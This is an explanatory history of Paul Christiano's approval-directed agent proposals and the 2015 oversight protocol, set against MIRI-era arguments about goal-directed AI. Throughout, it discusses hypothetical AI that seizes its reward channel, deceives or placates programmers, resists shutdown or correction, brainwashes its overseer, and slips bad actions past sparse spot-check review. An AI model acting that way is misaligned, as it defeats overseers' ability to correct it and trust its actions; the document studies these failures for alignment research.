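# Approval-directed and act-based agents, 2014 to 2016

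## What AI risk researchers were working on in 2014

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that takes whichever action it expects a human overseer to rate most highly. Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed the idea in December 2014 and kept working on it until the end of 2016, mostly on a public blog. He offered it as an alternative to the goal-directed agent, which picks actions by how well their predicted consequences serve an objective. In that time he also extended the proposal to overseers who get help from earlier versions of the AI system they are judging.

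Christiano called his subject "AI control", by which he meant getting a capable AI system to do what its users want. Most people today call this AI alignment, and "AI control" now often refers to containing a system that nobody trusts.

### Agents with goals

Most writers on AI risk in 2014 pictured an advanced AI as a goal-directed agent. Two publications from that year illustrate this view. *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, is about what might happen once machines outthink people. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) lays out the research programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley organisation of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and draws on Bostrom's book throughout. Soares and Fallenstein call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues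 beneficial goals. This definition assumes that the system has goals.

Part of the appeal was mathematical. Decision theory offers a compact account of ideal choice, and Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, start from it: go through the available actions, work out how much utility to expect from each, and take the best. In symbols, the agent picks the action *a* with the highest value of

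EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*)

where the sum runs over possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes action *a*, and U(*o*) is a number for how good that outcome is. Everything the designers want has to fit inside U. There was a practical reason too. People want machines that get things done without instructions for every step, and a machine with an objective can work out the steps for itself. Christiano found these expectations reasonable and had often defended them in arguments.

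The purest example of a reward-seeking agent is AIXI, a mathematical ideal from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with its observations, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected total future reward. No computer could run it, because the calculation has no finite bound, but it gives theorists an exact definition of a perfectly effective reward-seeker.

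Researchers also worried about how AIXI gets its reward, which arrives through its observations. Soares and Fallenstein expect that such an agent would find clever ways to seize its observation channel instead of pursuing what the reward was supposed to represent. Punishing it for trying would not help much, because a capable enough agent would then have a reason to placate its programmers until it could ignore them.

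The general argument was that a slightly wrong goal leads to disaster because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and people are currently using those resources. Almost any goal is also easier to reach if nobody switches the agent off or rewrites its goal, so the agent has an incentive to hide its intentions and resist correction. This requires no malice or lust for power, and the goal need not be very wrong, since whatever the designers leave out of U counts for nothing when the agent compares plans. MIRI's agenda gives the example of a superintelligent system that, in trying to cure cancer, steals resources, spreads robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere and kidnaps test subjects. Taylor et al. (2016) gave a similar example about a cure for Parkinson's disease. Operators might approve of a plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies, and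 disapprove of one that fills the world with robotic laboratories, but it is hard to write down an objective that favours the first plan and rules out the second.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that a very intelligent system could understand what its designers meant without pursuing it, so designers have to build it to pursue the intended goal. They draw an analogy to humans, who have worked out that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but still use contraceptives.

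Teaching an agent its goal by example can also go wrong. Suppose the designers label many observations of happy people as good and of suffering people as bad. The simplest rule that fits those labels may be that human-shaped things with happy expressions are good, and the agent could satisfy that rule by building many smiling animatronic dolls. The researchers wanted systems that detect when the training examples are ambiguous in this way and ask the operators what they meant.

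This work consisted almost entirely of arguments from idealised agents. The agenda's one striking piece of experimental evidence is a 2002 result by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used a genetic algorithm (a program that improves designs by random variation and selection) to design an oscillator circuit. The algorithm produced a circuit that used the tracks on its motherboard as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The result is good evidence that a search process can exploit features of the world that its designers never modelled, but not that a powerful learned system would have one stable goal, conceal it, or fight to keep it. Much of the argument does not apply if a useful system need not maximise some utility function U, and Christiano pursued this possibility.

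MIRI worked instead on the theory of ideal agents. One problem it studied was how an agent should reason about actions it does not take. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difficulty with two identical programs playing a Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Under causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, each program treats its opponent's choice as fixed, with some probability *p* of cooperation. Cooperating is then worth 2*p* and defecting 2*p* + 1, so each program defects whatever *p* is. But identical programs must make the same choice, so each gets 1 when both could have had 2 by cooperating.

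These researchers thought decision theory mattered for the safety of real machines because a system built on a poor theory of decisions might become very powerful and still choose badly, even with a good goal. Christiano saw the same difficulty but sought to avoid it, and in *Abstract approval-direction* he put this first among the advantages of his own approach.

MIRI's agenda also covered mistakes that designers discover late. Its researchers called a system "corrigible" if it reasons as if it might be flawed and so remains open to correction. They had no satisfactory formal account of this. Penalizing deception seemed hopeless to them, because it gives an agent a reason to do something just outside the definition of deception. They were working on toy versions of the problem, such as finding preferences under which an agent shuts down when someone presses a button but has no incentive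 to cause or prevent the press.

### Indirect normativity

If nobody can write down what is good, it may still be possible to write down a procedure for finding out, which Bostrom called indirect normativity. A direct specification would list what matters, such as happiness, freedom and the absence of pain. Under an indirect one, the system has to work out what its operators would conclude if they had more information and more time to think, and then pursue that.

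Christiano had written a detailed version in 2012 for the hardest case, in which the system understands only precise mathematical statements. The definition starts with a large body of data on how one person's brain responds to inputs, and uses the data to pick out a mathematical model of that person. It then describes an imaginary environment in which the modelled person has as much time and computing power as they like, and can use these to think, run experiments or consult copies of themselves. At the end the person writes down a utility function, and the AI's goal is to maximise it.

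The AI would reason about the simulation's probable output, so nobody would have to run it, much as a mathematician can form a view about a theorem without proving it. This makes the goal exact even though nobody knows in advance what it contains.

This construction is impressive in theory but very far from practical. It assumes a system that can reason well about an astronomically large computation. It also lets one person decide the whole future from a situation no human has ever been in, and Christiano came to think that such a person's priorities might drift, or that they might stop caring about the real world. Soares and Fallenstein cite his 2014 restatement as one possible way to extrapolate a person's wishes, and describe the related problems as still largely philosophical.

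His December 2014 proposal keeps the indirection but points it at single actions, where the earlier construction had pointed it at the entire future.

### What machines could learn

Discussions of Christiano's proposals keep returning to three ways of training a machine.

In supervised learning, people supply examples with the right answers attached, and an algorithm adjusts a model until it gives those answers. A model trained on thousands of photographs labelled "cat" or "no cat" will label new photographs fairly well, although nobody could have written the rule for recognising cats by hand. Researchers working on value learning hoped that human intentions might be learnable in the same way.

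In imitation learning, a program learns from examples of what a person did in different situations, treating the person's action as the right answer. For example, it can learn to play the board game Go by predicting the move an expert would make and then making it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program instead infers what the expert was trying to achieve and pursues that. Christiano described the conventional view in 2014 as that inferring the goal is harder but generalises better to unfamiliar situations.

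Reinforcement learning trains a program using scores instead of correct answers. In the episodic form, the program acts in separate rounds that each end in a score, and the algorithm makes behaviour that scored well more likely in later rounds. A program learning a video game might press buttons at random at first, and after many rounds press more often whatever tended to earn points. The algorithm credits an action only with points from the same round, so training doesn't directly reward sacrificing one round to do better in a later one. Christiano often relied on this kind of learner. *Concrete approval-directed agents* opens by assuming we have a powerful algorithm for episodic reinforcement learning, and asks how to use it to build a system that acts according to its user's values.

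Taking advanced AI capabilities as given was a large assumption at the time. In October 2014 the London company DeepMind described the Neural Turing Machine, a network with an external memory that it could read and write. It learned to copy and sort short sequences of random bits. In February 2015 DeepMind reported on a neural network that had learned 49 Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score, with separate training for each game. It reached at least three quarters of a professional tester's score on 29 of them, but made essentially no progress on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to do many things right before earning any points. Later systems surpassed both networks long ago.

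AlphaGo beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. DeepMind's researchers first trained a network to imitate experts, using about 30 million positions from human games, until it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time. They then improved it with reinforcement learning from games against itself and combined the results with a search through possible continuations.

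By early 2016 the component techniques worked very well in narrow settings with a clear score, but no network could sensibly evaluate a description of a proposed real-world action. Christiano therefore had to write about learners that did not exist yet and state which properties he was assuming they would have.

### Christiano and his readers

Christiano did his doctorate in learning theory, the branch of computer science in which researchers prove results about what an algorithm can learn, how much data it needs, and how many mistakes it makes. He finished the degree in 2017, according to Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for the podcast AXRP. His training shows in his posts, where he often assumes a learner with a stated guarantee and then asks what one could safely build with it.

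Christiano put the first approval-direction post on Medium, a general blogging site, as an experiment, because readers there could comment on individual sentences. Medium then became the home of his AI control blog, which was supported by a Future of Life Institute grant. Many of the broader arguments took place on LessWrong, the community forum that Yudkowsky had founded in 2009. MIRI ran the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum for more technical exchanges. Arbital, an explanatory website that Yudkowsky helped to start, carried copies of Christiano's posts, and the two argued in the comments below them. The Arbital index, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, lists 41 posts, including *The steering problem* and *The absentee billionaire*.

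The main dates, including two earlier posts on indirect normativity, are these:

- 2012: *A formalization of indirect normativity*, the construction with the simulated person.
- 27 August 2014: *Specifying "enlightened judgment" precisely (reprise)*, a return to the same problem.
- 1 December 2014: *Approval-directed agents*, the original proposal.
- 21 December 2014: *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, on overseers who consult the agent they are overseeing.
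- About a year after the original proposal: *Abstract approval-direction*, a comparison with a similar goal-directed design.
- 29 January 2016: *Humans consulting HCH*, about a person who can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies.
- Later in 2016: the ALBA proposal, which alternates between strengthening the overseer and training a new agent.

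## The approval-directed agent of 2014

In the post of 1 December 2014, of which Arbital's *Approval directed agents* is a copy, Christiano imagines a person called Hugh and an AI agent called Arthur. Hugh is the overseer. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In symbols, Arthur picks the action *a* with the highest value of

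E[R(*a*)] = Σ *r* · P(R(*a*) = *r*)

where R(*a*) is the rating Hugh would give, the sum runs over the possible ratings *r* between 0 and 1, and the probabilities are Arthur's.

This closely resembles the expected-utility formula, and Arthur is still maximising something, but R scores the action itself, whereas U scores outcomes. Consequences affect Arthur's choice only through Hugh's evaluation of the action. Arthur therefore has no reason to choose a plan that would work very well for reasons Hugh could never understand.

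One LessWrong reader restated the idea in terms of decision theory, as learning a person's utility function over actions rather than outcomes. The reader had in mind the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which derives a utility function from consistent choices between gambles. Christiano agreed that Arthur learns some transformation of Hugh's preferences, but he didn't think the theorem added much, because Arthur never faces a gamble over actions and can choose an action directly. Another reader saw a parallel with the split in ethics between deontologists, who judge acts, and consequentialists, who judge results. The parallel is limited, since Hugh can judge an act by its results.

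### A ceiling on quality

Arthur makes a decision only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits how good the decisions can be. Suppose Arthur is playing chess and finds a queen sacrifice that wins twenty moves later. A goal-directed chess program would play it, but Arthur won't if Hugh would think it was a blunder however long he studied the board.

Christiano gives five reasons why Hugh would want such an agent when he could make the decisions himself. The simplest is that Arthur predicts Hugh's ratings, so Hugh doesn't actually rate anything. He can oversee many agents at once and still take the day off. This doesn't make the decisions any better than Hugh's own, but a lot of automation only needs a machine that does what its owner would have done.

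Two more reasons come from the rating being hypothetical. The imagined Hugh can think about a decision for much longer than would be worth the real Hugh's time, and he can have powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. These do raise the limit on how well Arthur can act, because the imagined Hugh is better equipped to judge than the real one. But Arthur has to predict what someone would conclude in circumstances that never arise, and nobody can check those predictions against a real rating.

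Hugh can also judge smaller decisions. Instead of rating a chess program's final move, he might rate its choices about which continuations to explore. If Arthur makes billions of small decisions a second and the imagined Hugh thinks hard about each one, the whole system could be much smarter than Hugh. This is the most ambitious of the five, because the ceiling then applies to each small decision and not to their combined result. It assumes that the person judging such small decisions can still understand them.

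Finally, Hugh's abilities can grow over time with Arthur's help, an idea Christiano soon developed into a separate proposal. He was "cautiously optimistic" that all this would make approval-directed agents about as useful as goal-directed ones without an extremely powerful overseer, but whether it would was one of his three biggest concerns.

A commenter on *recent ai safety work*, another LessWrong post, took an approval-directed agent to be a near-perfect simulation of a person with extra time to think, and asked how it differed from an upload, a working copy of someone's mind on a computer. A reader of the December post argued that anyone who can simulate Hugh might as well use the simulation. But Arthur only needs predictions good enough to rank actions. Christiano thought even a fairly weak reasoner could learn that Hugh tends to approve of actions that get him candy and disapprove of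 actions that take control away from him, and neither lesson requires a copy of Hugh. The objection is stronger against versions in which the imagined Hugh thinks for a very long time, because it is hard to see how Arthur could predict Hugh's conclusions without doing much of the same thinking.

### How Hugh should rate

If Arthur knew exactly what Hugh would say, Hugh could rate the best action 1 and everything else 0, and Arthur would in effect be following instructions. Usually Arthur won't know, so the ratings between 0 and 1 matter. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. The 1% is Christiano's figure, but the ratings in the table are added for illustration.

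| How Hugh rates | Action | Rating if the bridge is sound (99%) | Rating if it would collapse (1%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for whatever is best in hindsight | Drive | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| | Stop | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| By how good the outcome is | Drive | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| | Stop | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

Under the first scheme, Arthur drives because driving is very probably the best action. This ignores that a needless stop wastes only a few minutes, while a collapse could kill someone. Under the second scheme, Arthur stops because a needless stop loses only 0.005 of the rating, while a collapse loses all of it. With these ratings, Arthur would drive only if it put the risk of collapse below 0.5%.

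Christiano also suggested that Hugh judge by what Arthur knew at the time, and give driving a high rating only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. He thought Hugh should probably consider both the outcome and what Arthur knew. Rating by outcomes brings back some of the utility function U that approval-direction was supposed to do without, though only for one choice at a time and only as far as Hugh can foresee the results. Rating by what Arthur knew requires Hugh to find that out. Christiano suggested giving Hugh the time and resources to study Arthur's thoughts, letting several imagined Hughs pass information to each other, or having Hugh approve only those internal changes that a person could follow. He did not work out any of these in the post, and he returned to the problem in later work, where he called it "informed oversight".

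He also recommends that Hugh sometimes make Arthur consult the real Hugh when the stakes are high, even if Arthur knows the right answer. That way, Arthur will also ask when it wrongly believes it knows.

### Three claimed advantages

The first advantage is a practical route to indirect normativity. An overseer who evaluates outcomes must, in principle, evaluate the entire future of the universe, which Christiano thought was overkill for any machine people would build soon. An overseer who evaluates actions has much less to evaluate. *Abstract approval-direction* illustrates this with an AI that must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. People who reflected for long enough could discover which. But to get the AI to choose well, the overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond given what the AI knows, so it is enough for the overseer to know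 everything the AI knows.

It also makes the imagined reflection less unusual. Christiano expected someone who thinks for a few hours at their own desk under normal conditions to drift much less than the simulated person in his 2012 construction.

Christiano wanted to get from a few hours at a desk to the kind of wisdom Bostrom had in mind by starting with simple agents and simple overseers and strengthening both together. He expected this process to converge on the right result, provided the simple overseers approve of moving to more powerful ones and can recognise real improvements. He gave no proof. The second condition is demanding because an overseer who misjudges one upgrade passes the mistake on to a more capable successor.

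The second advantage is that designers don't have to lock in their decisions. Christiano thought a goal-directed AI with a bad decision theory might be unable to correct it by itself, just as it might be unable to correct a wrong goal. Arthur responds to an unforeseen situation in whatever way Hugh would most approve of, so nobody has to choose the response beforehand. If Hugh would like Arthur to look for flaws in its own design, it does. It can change how it reasons and even its overseer.

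In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano applied the same thought to corrigibility, the openness to correction that MIRI had been trying to formalise. Suppose a user has firmly told an agent to switch off, but the agent believes it could serve the user better by staying on. The agent still shuts down if the user would rate that action most highly. An approval-directed agent also wouldn't take a user's brain apart to learn what the user wants, since it can easily predict that the user would object. Christiano conceded that this doesn't explain how a reasoner should recognise that its own reasoning might be flawed, since it leaves that question to the human.

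This openness protects against mistakes that Hugh would want to fix, but not against bad changes that he approves of. Approval-directed agents inherit their stability from their overseers, as Christiano put it, so Arthur remains approval-directed only if Hugh would want it to. When Christiano republished the post in 2018, one reader warned that anyone who talked Hugh into giving up the role of overseer would gain influence over everything Arthur did afterwards.

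The third advantage is that errors should do less damage. Christiano imagines that Hugh feels apathetic and evaluates actions only superficially. The resulting agent would be lackadaisical, and Hugh would soon notice. It wouldn't aggressively pursue a distorted version of his values or try to hide the problem, as an agent with a slightly wrong goal might. If Arthur is smarter than Hugh expected, some of that intelligence goes to waste, which people can fix by trial and error.

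Apathy is a convenient example, though, because it makes all of Hugh's ratings vaguer. Mistakes that lead Hugh to rate a few bad actions as excellent are more dangerous, since Arthur takes the action with the highest expected rating and so tends to choose them. If Hugh would badly overrate one of a thousand available actions, Arthur may well choose it. Christiano acknowledges elsewhere in the post that an agent maximising Hugh's approval might find the actions Hugh misunderstands and take them.

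Christiano also considers what happens if the designers accidentally specify the wrong overseer. This could lead to deception, because a rational impostor would approve of actions that look reasonable to Hugh so that Hugh wouldn't find the bug and end its influence. Christiano thinks this mistake is unlikely, because a botched description of Hugh probably doesn't describe another mind of similar intelligence and is more likely to describe nothing that works.

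### What Arthur would run on

Christiano said he didn't know what a sophisticated AI would look like, so he imagined a black box that does the hard work and asked how to get approval-directed behaviour out of it. He considered three kinds of box.

A system that can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language is the easiest to use. The programmers ask it to suppose that Hugh understands the situation, has a few hours to think, and must say how good action *a* is on a scale from 0 to 1. They repeat the question for every available action and take the one with the highest expected answer. They can use a more powerful overseer just by describing a different person in the question. This method assumes that there are few enough actions to list.

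A "math intuition module" is at the opposite extreme. It can assign probabilities only to exact statements, such as that a certain algorithm returns a certain output on a certain input. For this case, Christiano could reuse his earlier construction with the simulated person to define a rating of an action. He was hesitant about the definitions but encouraged that he could address such an extreme case at all. He expected real systems to fall between these two extremes, sharing some but not all of their designers' concepts.

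The third box learns from labelled examples, as in ordinary supervised learning. Arthur keeps a probabilistic model of what its sensors observe and how much Hugh approves of each possible action at each step. At step *T* it takes the action with the highest expected approval, records the next observation, and moves to step *T* + 1. Hugh can enter a rating at any time for any action at any step, including actions Arthur didn't take, and Arthur then updates its model.

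A clever enough Arthur would eventually work out that "approval" means whatever Hugh later types in. This makes some strange failures possible. If Arthur expects an intruder to get to the keyboard one day and enter ratings for today's actions, those ratings can affect what Arthur does today. In the worst case, this change in Arthur's behaviour lets the intruder in. Arthur might also conclude that it is living in a simulation run by someone trying to steer it. Or the simplest explanation of Hugh's ratings might be a program that imitates them in order to influence Arthur.

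Of the three versions, Christiano felt least comfortable with this one. He thought it was promising and much better than AIXI, but he wouldn't have wanted to use it in a high-stakes situation.

It was also the version closest to how people build AI systems now. He was even more doubtful about what he called black-box search, which means trying out possible agents without looking inside them and keeping the ones whose behaviour shows signs of intelligence. He thought this probably couldn't produce approval-directed agents, because there is little data on approval to select with, the designers have no control over what goes on inside, and an agent that earns high ratings in every test might not care about ratings anywhere else. He noted that the shortage of data and the gap between tests and real use would also trouble anyone trying to select for a good goal. He thought people were unlikely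 to build AI this way, though he didn't rule it out. He expected such searches to produce components, such as a network that recognises objects for a larger navigation system.

The first version of the proposal was mainly for systems that designers assemble from parts they understand. By 2016 Christiano had changed his mind, and in notes added to a later version of the post he wrote that approval-directed agents could probably be produced by black-box search or stochastic gradient descent, which trains a neural network through many small corrections. He now wanted to handle systems trained almost entirely this way, and thought learning from examples was the closest match among his three boxes.

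The 2014 post contains no experiment, and all three boxes were imaginary. The closest it comes to a working case is a small example from Christiano's own programming. He had written a function that used a simple rule to choose between two methods for the next step of an optimisation, and it performed poorly. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his label. The program would then follow the prediction, or ask him for more examples when it was unsure. Supervised learning in 2014 was easily good enough for that, but choosing between two numerical methods gives no opportunity for deception and has hardly any consequences that the programmer couldn't understand.

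### Approval for the steps of reasoning

To predict Hugh, Arthur must decide which calculations to run. If it chooses them to improve its predictions, then it pursues a goal internally, even if its outward actions follow Hugh's approval.

Christiano proposed applying the rule to these internal decisions too. Arthur would run a calculation because Hugh would rate running it highly. Christiano argued that if Hugh's judgements are coherent, steps that Hugh rates highly lead to overall behaviour that Hugh approves of, much as steps that each maximise some quantity lead to behaviour that maximises it.

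He thought internal approval-direction might be better than maximising Hugh's approval. An agent that will use any means to get a high rating has a reason to look for actions that Hugh would rate highly only because he misunderstands them. An internally approval-directed agent would start such a search only if Hugh would approve of it, and he wouldn't.

An obvious worry is infinite regress, since working out whether Hugh would approve of a calculation is itself a calculation. At some level a program has to move data from one register to another just because that is the next instruction. Christiano replied that the same is true of goal-directed agents. Nobody expects a chess program to consider whether each machine instruction will help it win. Its programmers pick instructions and rules of thumb that serve the goal, and the program follows them. The programmers of an approval-directed agent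 would pick theirs so that the overall result is what Hugh approves of. The rules of thumb would often be the same for both kinds of agent, but their designers would try to preserve different things as they refined the system.

This answer is reasonable if designers choose the rules of thumb, but it applies much less to a large trained network, where the rules come from training. Christiano wrote in the post that probably the most important question for further work was whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behaviour inside it. He guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed.

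About a year later, in *Abstract approval-direction*, he still preferred to give each internal decision its own standard of approval, but he no longer saw a serious problem with the agent making every internal decision to win approval for its final action. If the agent had a faulty idea of how to pursue goals, that idea would operate only while it was choosing a single action, and the action would still have to score well. The best counterexample he could find was extortion, which he didn't take very seriously. Someone might create many copies of the agent's memory-management component in situations that reward forgetting, and so pressure the real one into forgetting a critical fact.

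### Could Arthur manipulate Hugh?

The main objection in the LessWrong discussion of December 2014 was that Arthur would learn to manipulate the Hugh in its own model. One reader asked why Arthur, if it wants the highest rating from an imagined person, wouldn't show that person whatever produces it, even hypnosis or brainwashing. Adding approval at lower levels didn't seem to help, because each level would solve the problem for the level above but have the same problem itself.

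Christiano replied that the trouble arises only if there is a goal-directed level beneath the lowest approval-directed one. The agent should be approval-directed down to the lowest level where that makes sense, with only simple rules and algorithms below it. Then nothing in the system would be looking for ways to brainwash anyone. This answers the objection if such an agent is possible, but Christiano wasn't sure it was. In the same thread, he said his largest concern was whether high-level approval-directed behaviour would emerge from low-level approval-directed behaviour. He thought the process might be more brittle than its goal-directed equivalent.

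Another reader questioned his claim that the Arthur that learns from examples would not try to manipulate Hugh's ratings. Arthur seemed to this reader like a version of AIXI that maximizes only its next reward. Such an agent would still take over the rating terminal, or show Hugh an argument that scrambled his values, if it could do so in one step.

Christiano answered with a choice between two actions, doing nothing and hacking Hugh. Four ratings matter, because Hugh might rate each action either as himself or after the hack. The numbers here are only for illustration:

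| | Rating from Hugh as he is | Rating from hacked Hugh |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hack Hugh | 0.1 | 1 |

The short-sighted AIXI compares doing nothing, which leaves Hugh as he is and earns 0.9, with hacking, which earns 1 from the hacked Hugh. So it hacks him. Arthur doesn't count the change in Hugh as a benefit of the action. It first estimates the probability *p* that Hugh will end up hacked, and then uses that same *p* to work out the expected rating of both actions:

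Do nothing: 0.9(1 − *p*) + 0.1*p* = 0.9 − 0.8*p*

Hack Hugh: 0.1(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 0.1 + 0.9*p*

(Christiano's comment swapped the two probabilities, but his conclusion fits the version here.) Hacking comes out ahead only if *p* is above about 0.47. Arthur will therefore do whatever it expects to do, whether that is hacking Hugh or leaving him alone. Christiano admitted that the belief could be self-fulfilling, and that it was hard to know which way a real system would go.

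He relied more on two other protections. The first has Hugh rate each action as he would if it had not happened, so the hacked Hugh's rating never counts. In the example, this sets *p* to zero, and hacking scores 0.1. The second makes actions so small that no single one could contain a whole plan for seizing control.

A third reader had objected that people approve of actions in a situation and for a purpose, which makes small actions hard to judge. If Arthur asks whether to move its foot a little to the left, Hugh can think for hours and still have nothing useful to say. The step might be the first of a walk across the room to release a nanovirus. The reader thought Christiano had only moved the difficulty of specifying human values somewhere else. Christiano agreed that he had moved it, and said he had meant to move it into the AI's predictions about what Hugh would approve of. Small actions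 are still a problem, because the smaller an action is, the more Hugh has to know about Arthur's plans to judge it, even though the action can do less harm alone.

Asking Hugh as he is now doesn't settle the matter either, because he has to hear about an action before he can rate it. In 2018 a reader described an extreme case in which a computer with unlimited power shows a perfect simulation of Hugh a description of every possible action. At least one of those descriptions would brainwash the simulated Hugh into full approval. Christiano had already accepted a version of this worry in *Abstract approval-direction*, for systems that learn from real human ratings. The incentive to manipulate arises only when a person looks at a proposed action, not when the agent carries it out. But the agent would still favour actions that distort the judgement of anyone who looks at them. Christiano noted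 that some safety researchers considered this a deal-breaker.

Steven Byrnes returned to the idea in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). He doubts that iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a later training scheme of Christiano's, would work very well, but thinks approval-direction may have merit. He follows Abram Demski, who in 2018 compared it to a fix for agents that tamper with their own utility functions. An agent that judges plans with its current utility function has no reason to edit that function, because the current function gives a low score to the plan to edit it. Similarly, an agent that asks the current human about a plan to brainwash them should find that they oppose it.

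Byrnes takes two difficulties from Demski. First, a real person can't inspect billions of plans written in terms of a machine's own concepts, so the agent needs a learned substitute for the person, and it isn't clear what happens when the substitute's judgments differ from the person's. Second, once the agent uses that substitute in its reasoning, gaps in the substitute's knowledge limit the agent. Byrnes imagines an AI that is trying to invent nanotechnology and wonders whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The overseer doesn't know what that means, so the AI can't use a faithful model of the overseer to decide whether to go ahead.

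## The 2015 protocol for training on approval

The 2014 proposal relied on an imaginary black box for most of Arthur's workings. In 2015, Christiano's *Concrete approval-directed agents* described a training procedure that uses two learning algorithms, A and B, and a human operator who occasionally scores what they do.

Christiano set a demanding standard for the protocol. If developers can automate a task at some cost, they should be able to build an approval-directed agent that does the same task for not much more, in a way the operator is happy with. For example, if they could train a system that would design a rocket whenever rockets helped it make more paperclips, they should be able to use the same technology to build an approval-directed agent that designs a rocket without side effects the operator would object to. He wanted this to stay true as learning algorithms improved, a property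 he called scalability.

### How the protocol works

The protocol assumes that A and B are both good at episodic reinforcement learning. In *Problem*, a post about getting safe AI out of such learners, Christiano makes "good" precise. Take any fixed way of behaving, X, and any series of episodes. The learner's regret is

total reward from using X in every episode − total reward the learner earned

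A learner is competitive with X if its regret stays small, and "human-level" if it is competitive with a particular person. It can still make mistakes while it learns, but not too many in total. Christiano thought this was almost no assumption, because any system that does well across a range of real environments should also do well in a series of scored rounds. He also thought reinforcement learning might be the hardest ability to use safely.

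Whenever the system needs to act, it goes through these steps:

1. A proposes an action. With probability 99%, the system simply takes it.
2. In the other 1% of cases, B can challenge the proposal. If B doesn't, the system takes the action and B gets a payoff of 0.
3. If B does challenge, the system holds the action back and notifies the operator.
4. The operator investigates with as many AI assistants as she likes. They follow the same protocol, but without the 99% shortcut, so B can challenge anything they propose.
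5. She gives A a score of +1 if the proposal seems good and −1 if it doesn't. She gives B +1 if the challenge was appropriate and −1 if it wasn't.
6. The system drops the proposal and asks A for a new one.

For example, A might manage a company's computers and propose installing some software. If B challenges the proposal, the operator could ask one assistant to look for ways the software might do harm and another to check the first assistant's findings.

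B's payoffs determine how cautious it is. If B thinks the operator will find a challenge appropriate with probability *p*, it expects to earn *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 from challenging and 0 from staying silent. So it challenges only when *p* is above one half. If the operator rewarded only challenges to actions that were bad, B would let through an action with a 10% chance of disaster. The operator therefore has to reward B for raising a serious risk even when the action turns out to be fine.

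### Why A acts as if someone will check

The operator sees very few of A's actions, but A has to behave well every time. The protocol tries to achieve this by scoring A only in reviewed cases and using only those cases as labelled training data. A chooses each action without knowing whether a review will follow. Its choice can affect its score only if one does, so A does best by always choosing the action that would score highest in a review.

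Leaving unreviewed actions out is different from counting them as zeros, because B influences which proposals the operator sees. As an invented example, suppose B challenges 10% of the X proposals that reach it and 2% of the Y proposals, and that reviewed proposals score 0.5 on average for X and 1 for Y. If unreviewed proposals counted as zero, X would average 0.05 and Y only 0.02, so A would learn to prefer the worse proposal because the operator reviews it more often. With unreviewed proposals left out, A compares 0.5 with 1 and prefers Y.

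Christiano describes a simpler form of this idea in *Human in counterfactual loop*. There, a machine consults a person about perhaps one decision in 100,000, and otherwise does what it predicts the person would have told it to do. The consultations can't stop altogether, because the person would get out of practice and the machine might have too little data to predict the person's instructions.

*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* compares this protocol with the usual approach of collecting labelled examples, training a system on them and releasing it. Such a system can go wrong after release because the world changes, or because it has learned a pattern that held only in the examples. Under the protocol, people instead keep scoring a random sample of the system's real decisions, chosen after the system has made them. As long as the system can't predict which decisions will be chosen,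 it can't distinguish training cases from any others. If it behaves well in the cases people score, it should also behave well in the rest.

The protocol with two learners weakens this guarantee. B receives a random 1% of actions but selects which of them the operator scores, so the scored actions are not a random sample. If B never detects some kind of bad action, A never gets a low score for it.

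### What the reviews cost

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the system takes 1,000,000 actions, so about 10,000 reach B. If B challenges 5% of those, the operator has to review 500.

But reviews can lead to more reviews, because B can challenge the assistants too. Say the operator uses *n* assistant actions in each review and B challenges a fraction *c* of them. Each review then causes *nc* more, each of those causes another *nc*, and so on. For every initial review, the total is

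1 + *nc* + (*nc*)² + … = 1/(1 − *nc*)

With *n* = 10 and *c* = 0.05, the total is 2, so the 500 reviews become 1,000. With *n* = 18, the total is 10, so they become 5,000. At *n* = 20, *nc* reaches 1 and the sum is infinite, so the operator would never finish. She can rely heavily on assistants only if B rarely challenges them. The calculation assumes she uses the same amount of help at every level. She could use less when reviewing her assistants, but then she would judge them less well.

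Checking rarely also means that A learns slowly from its mistakes. In *Handling adversarial errors*, Christiano considers a learner that gets feedback on a random 1% of its decisions. On average, it makes 100 bad decisions for each one that gets feedback, so it makes about 1,000 to get feedback on ten. In the protocol, A gets a low score only if B also challenges the bad action. If B challenges half of the bad actions it sees, A makes about 200 bad proposals before its first low score, and the system carries out nearly all of them. Christiano thought this slow learning was the biggest reason to check often.

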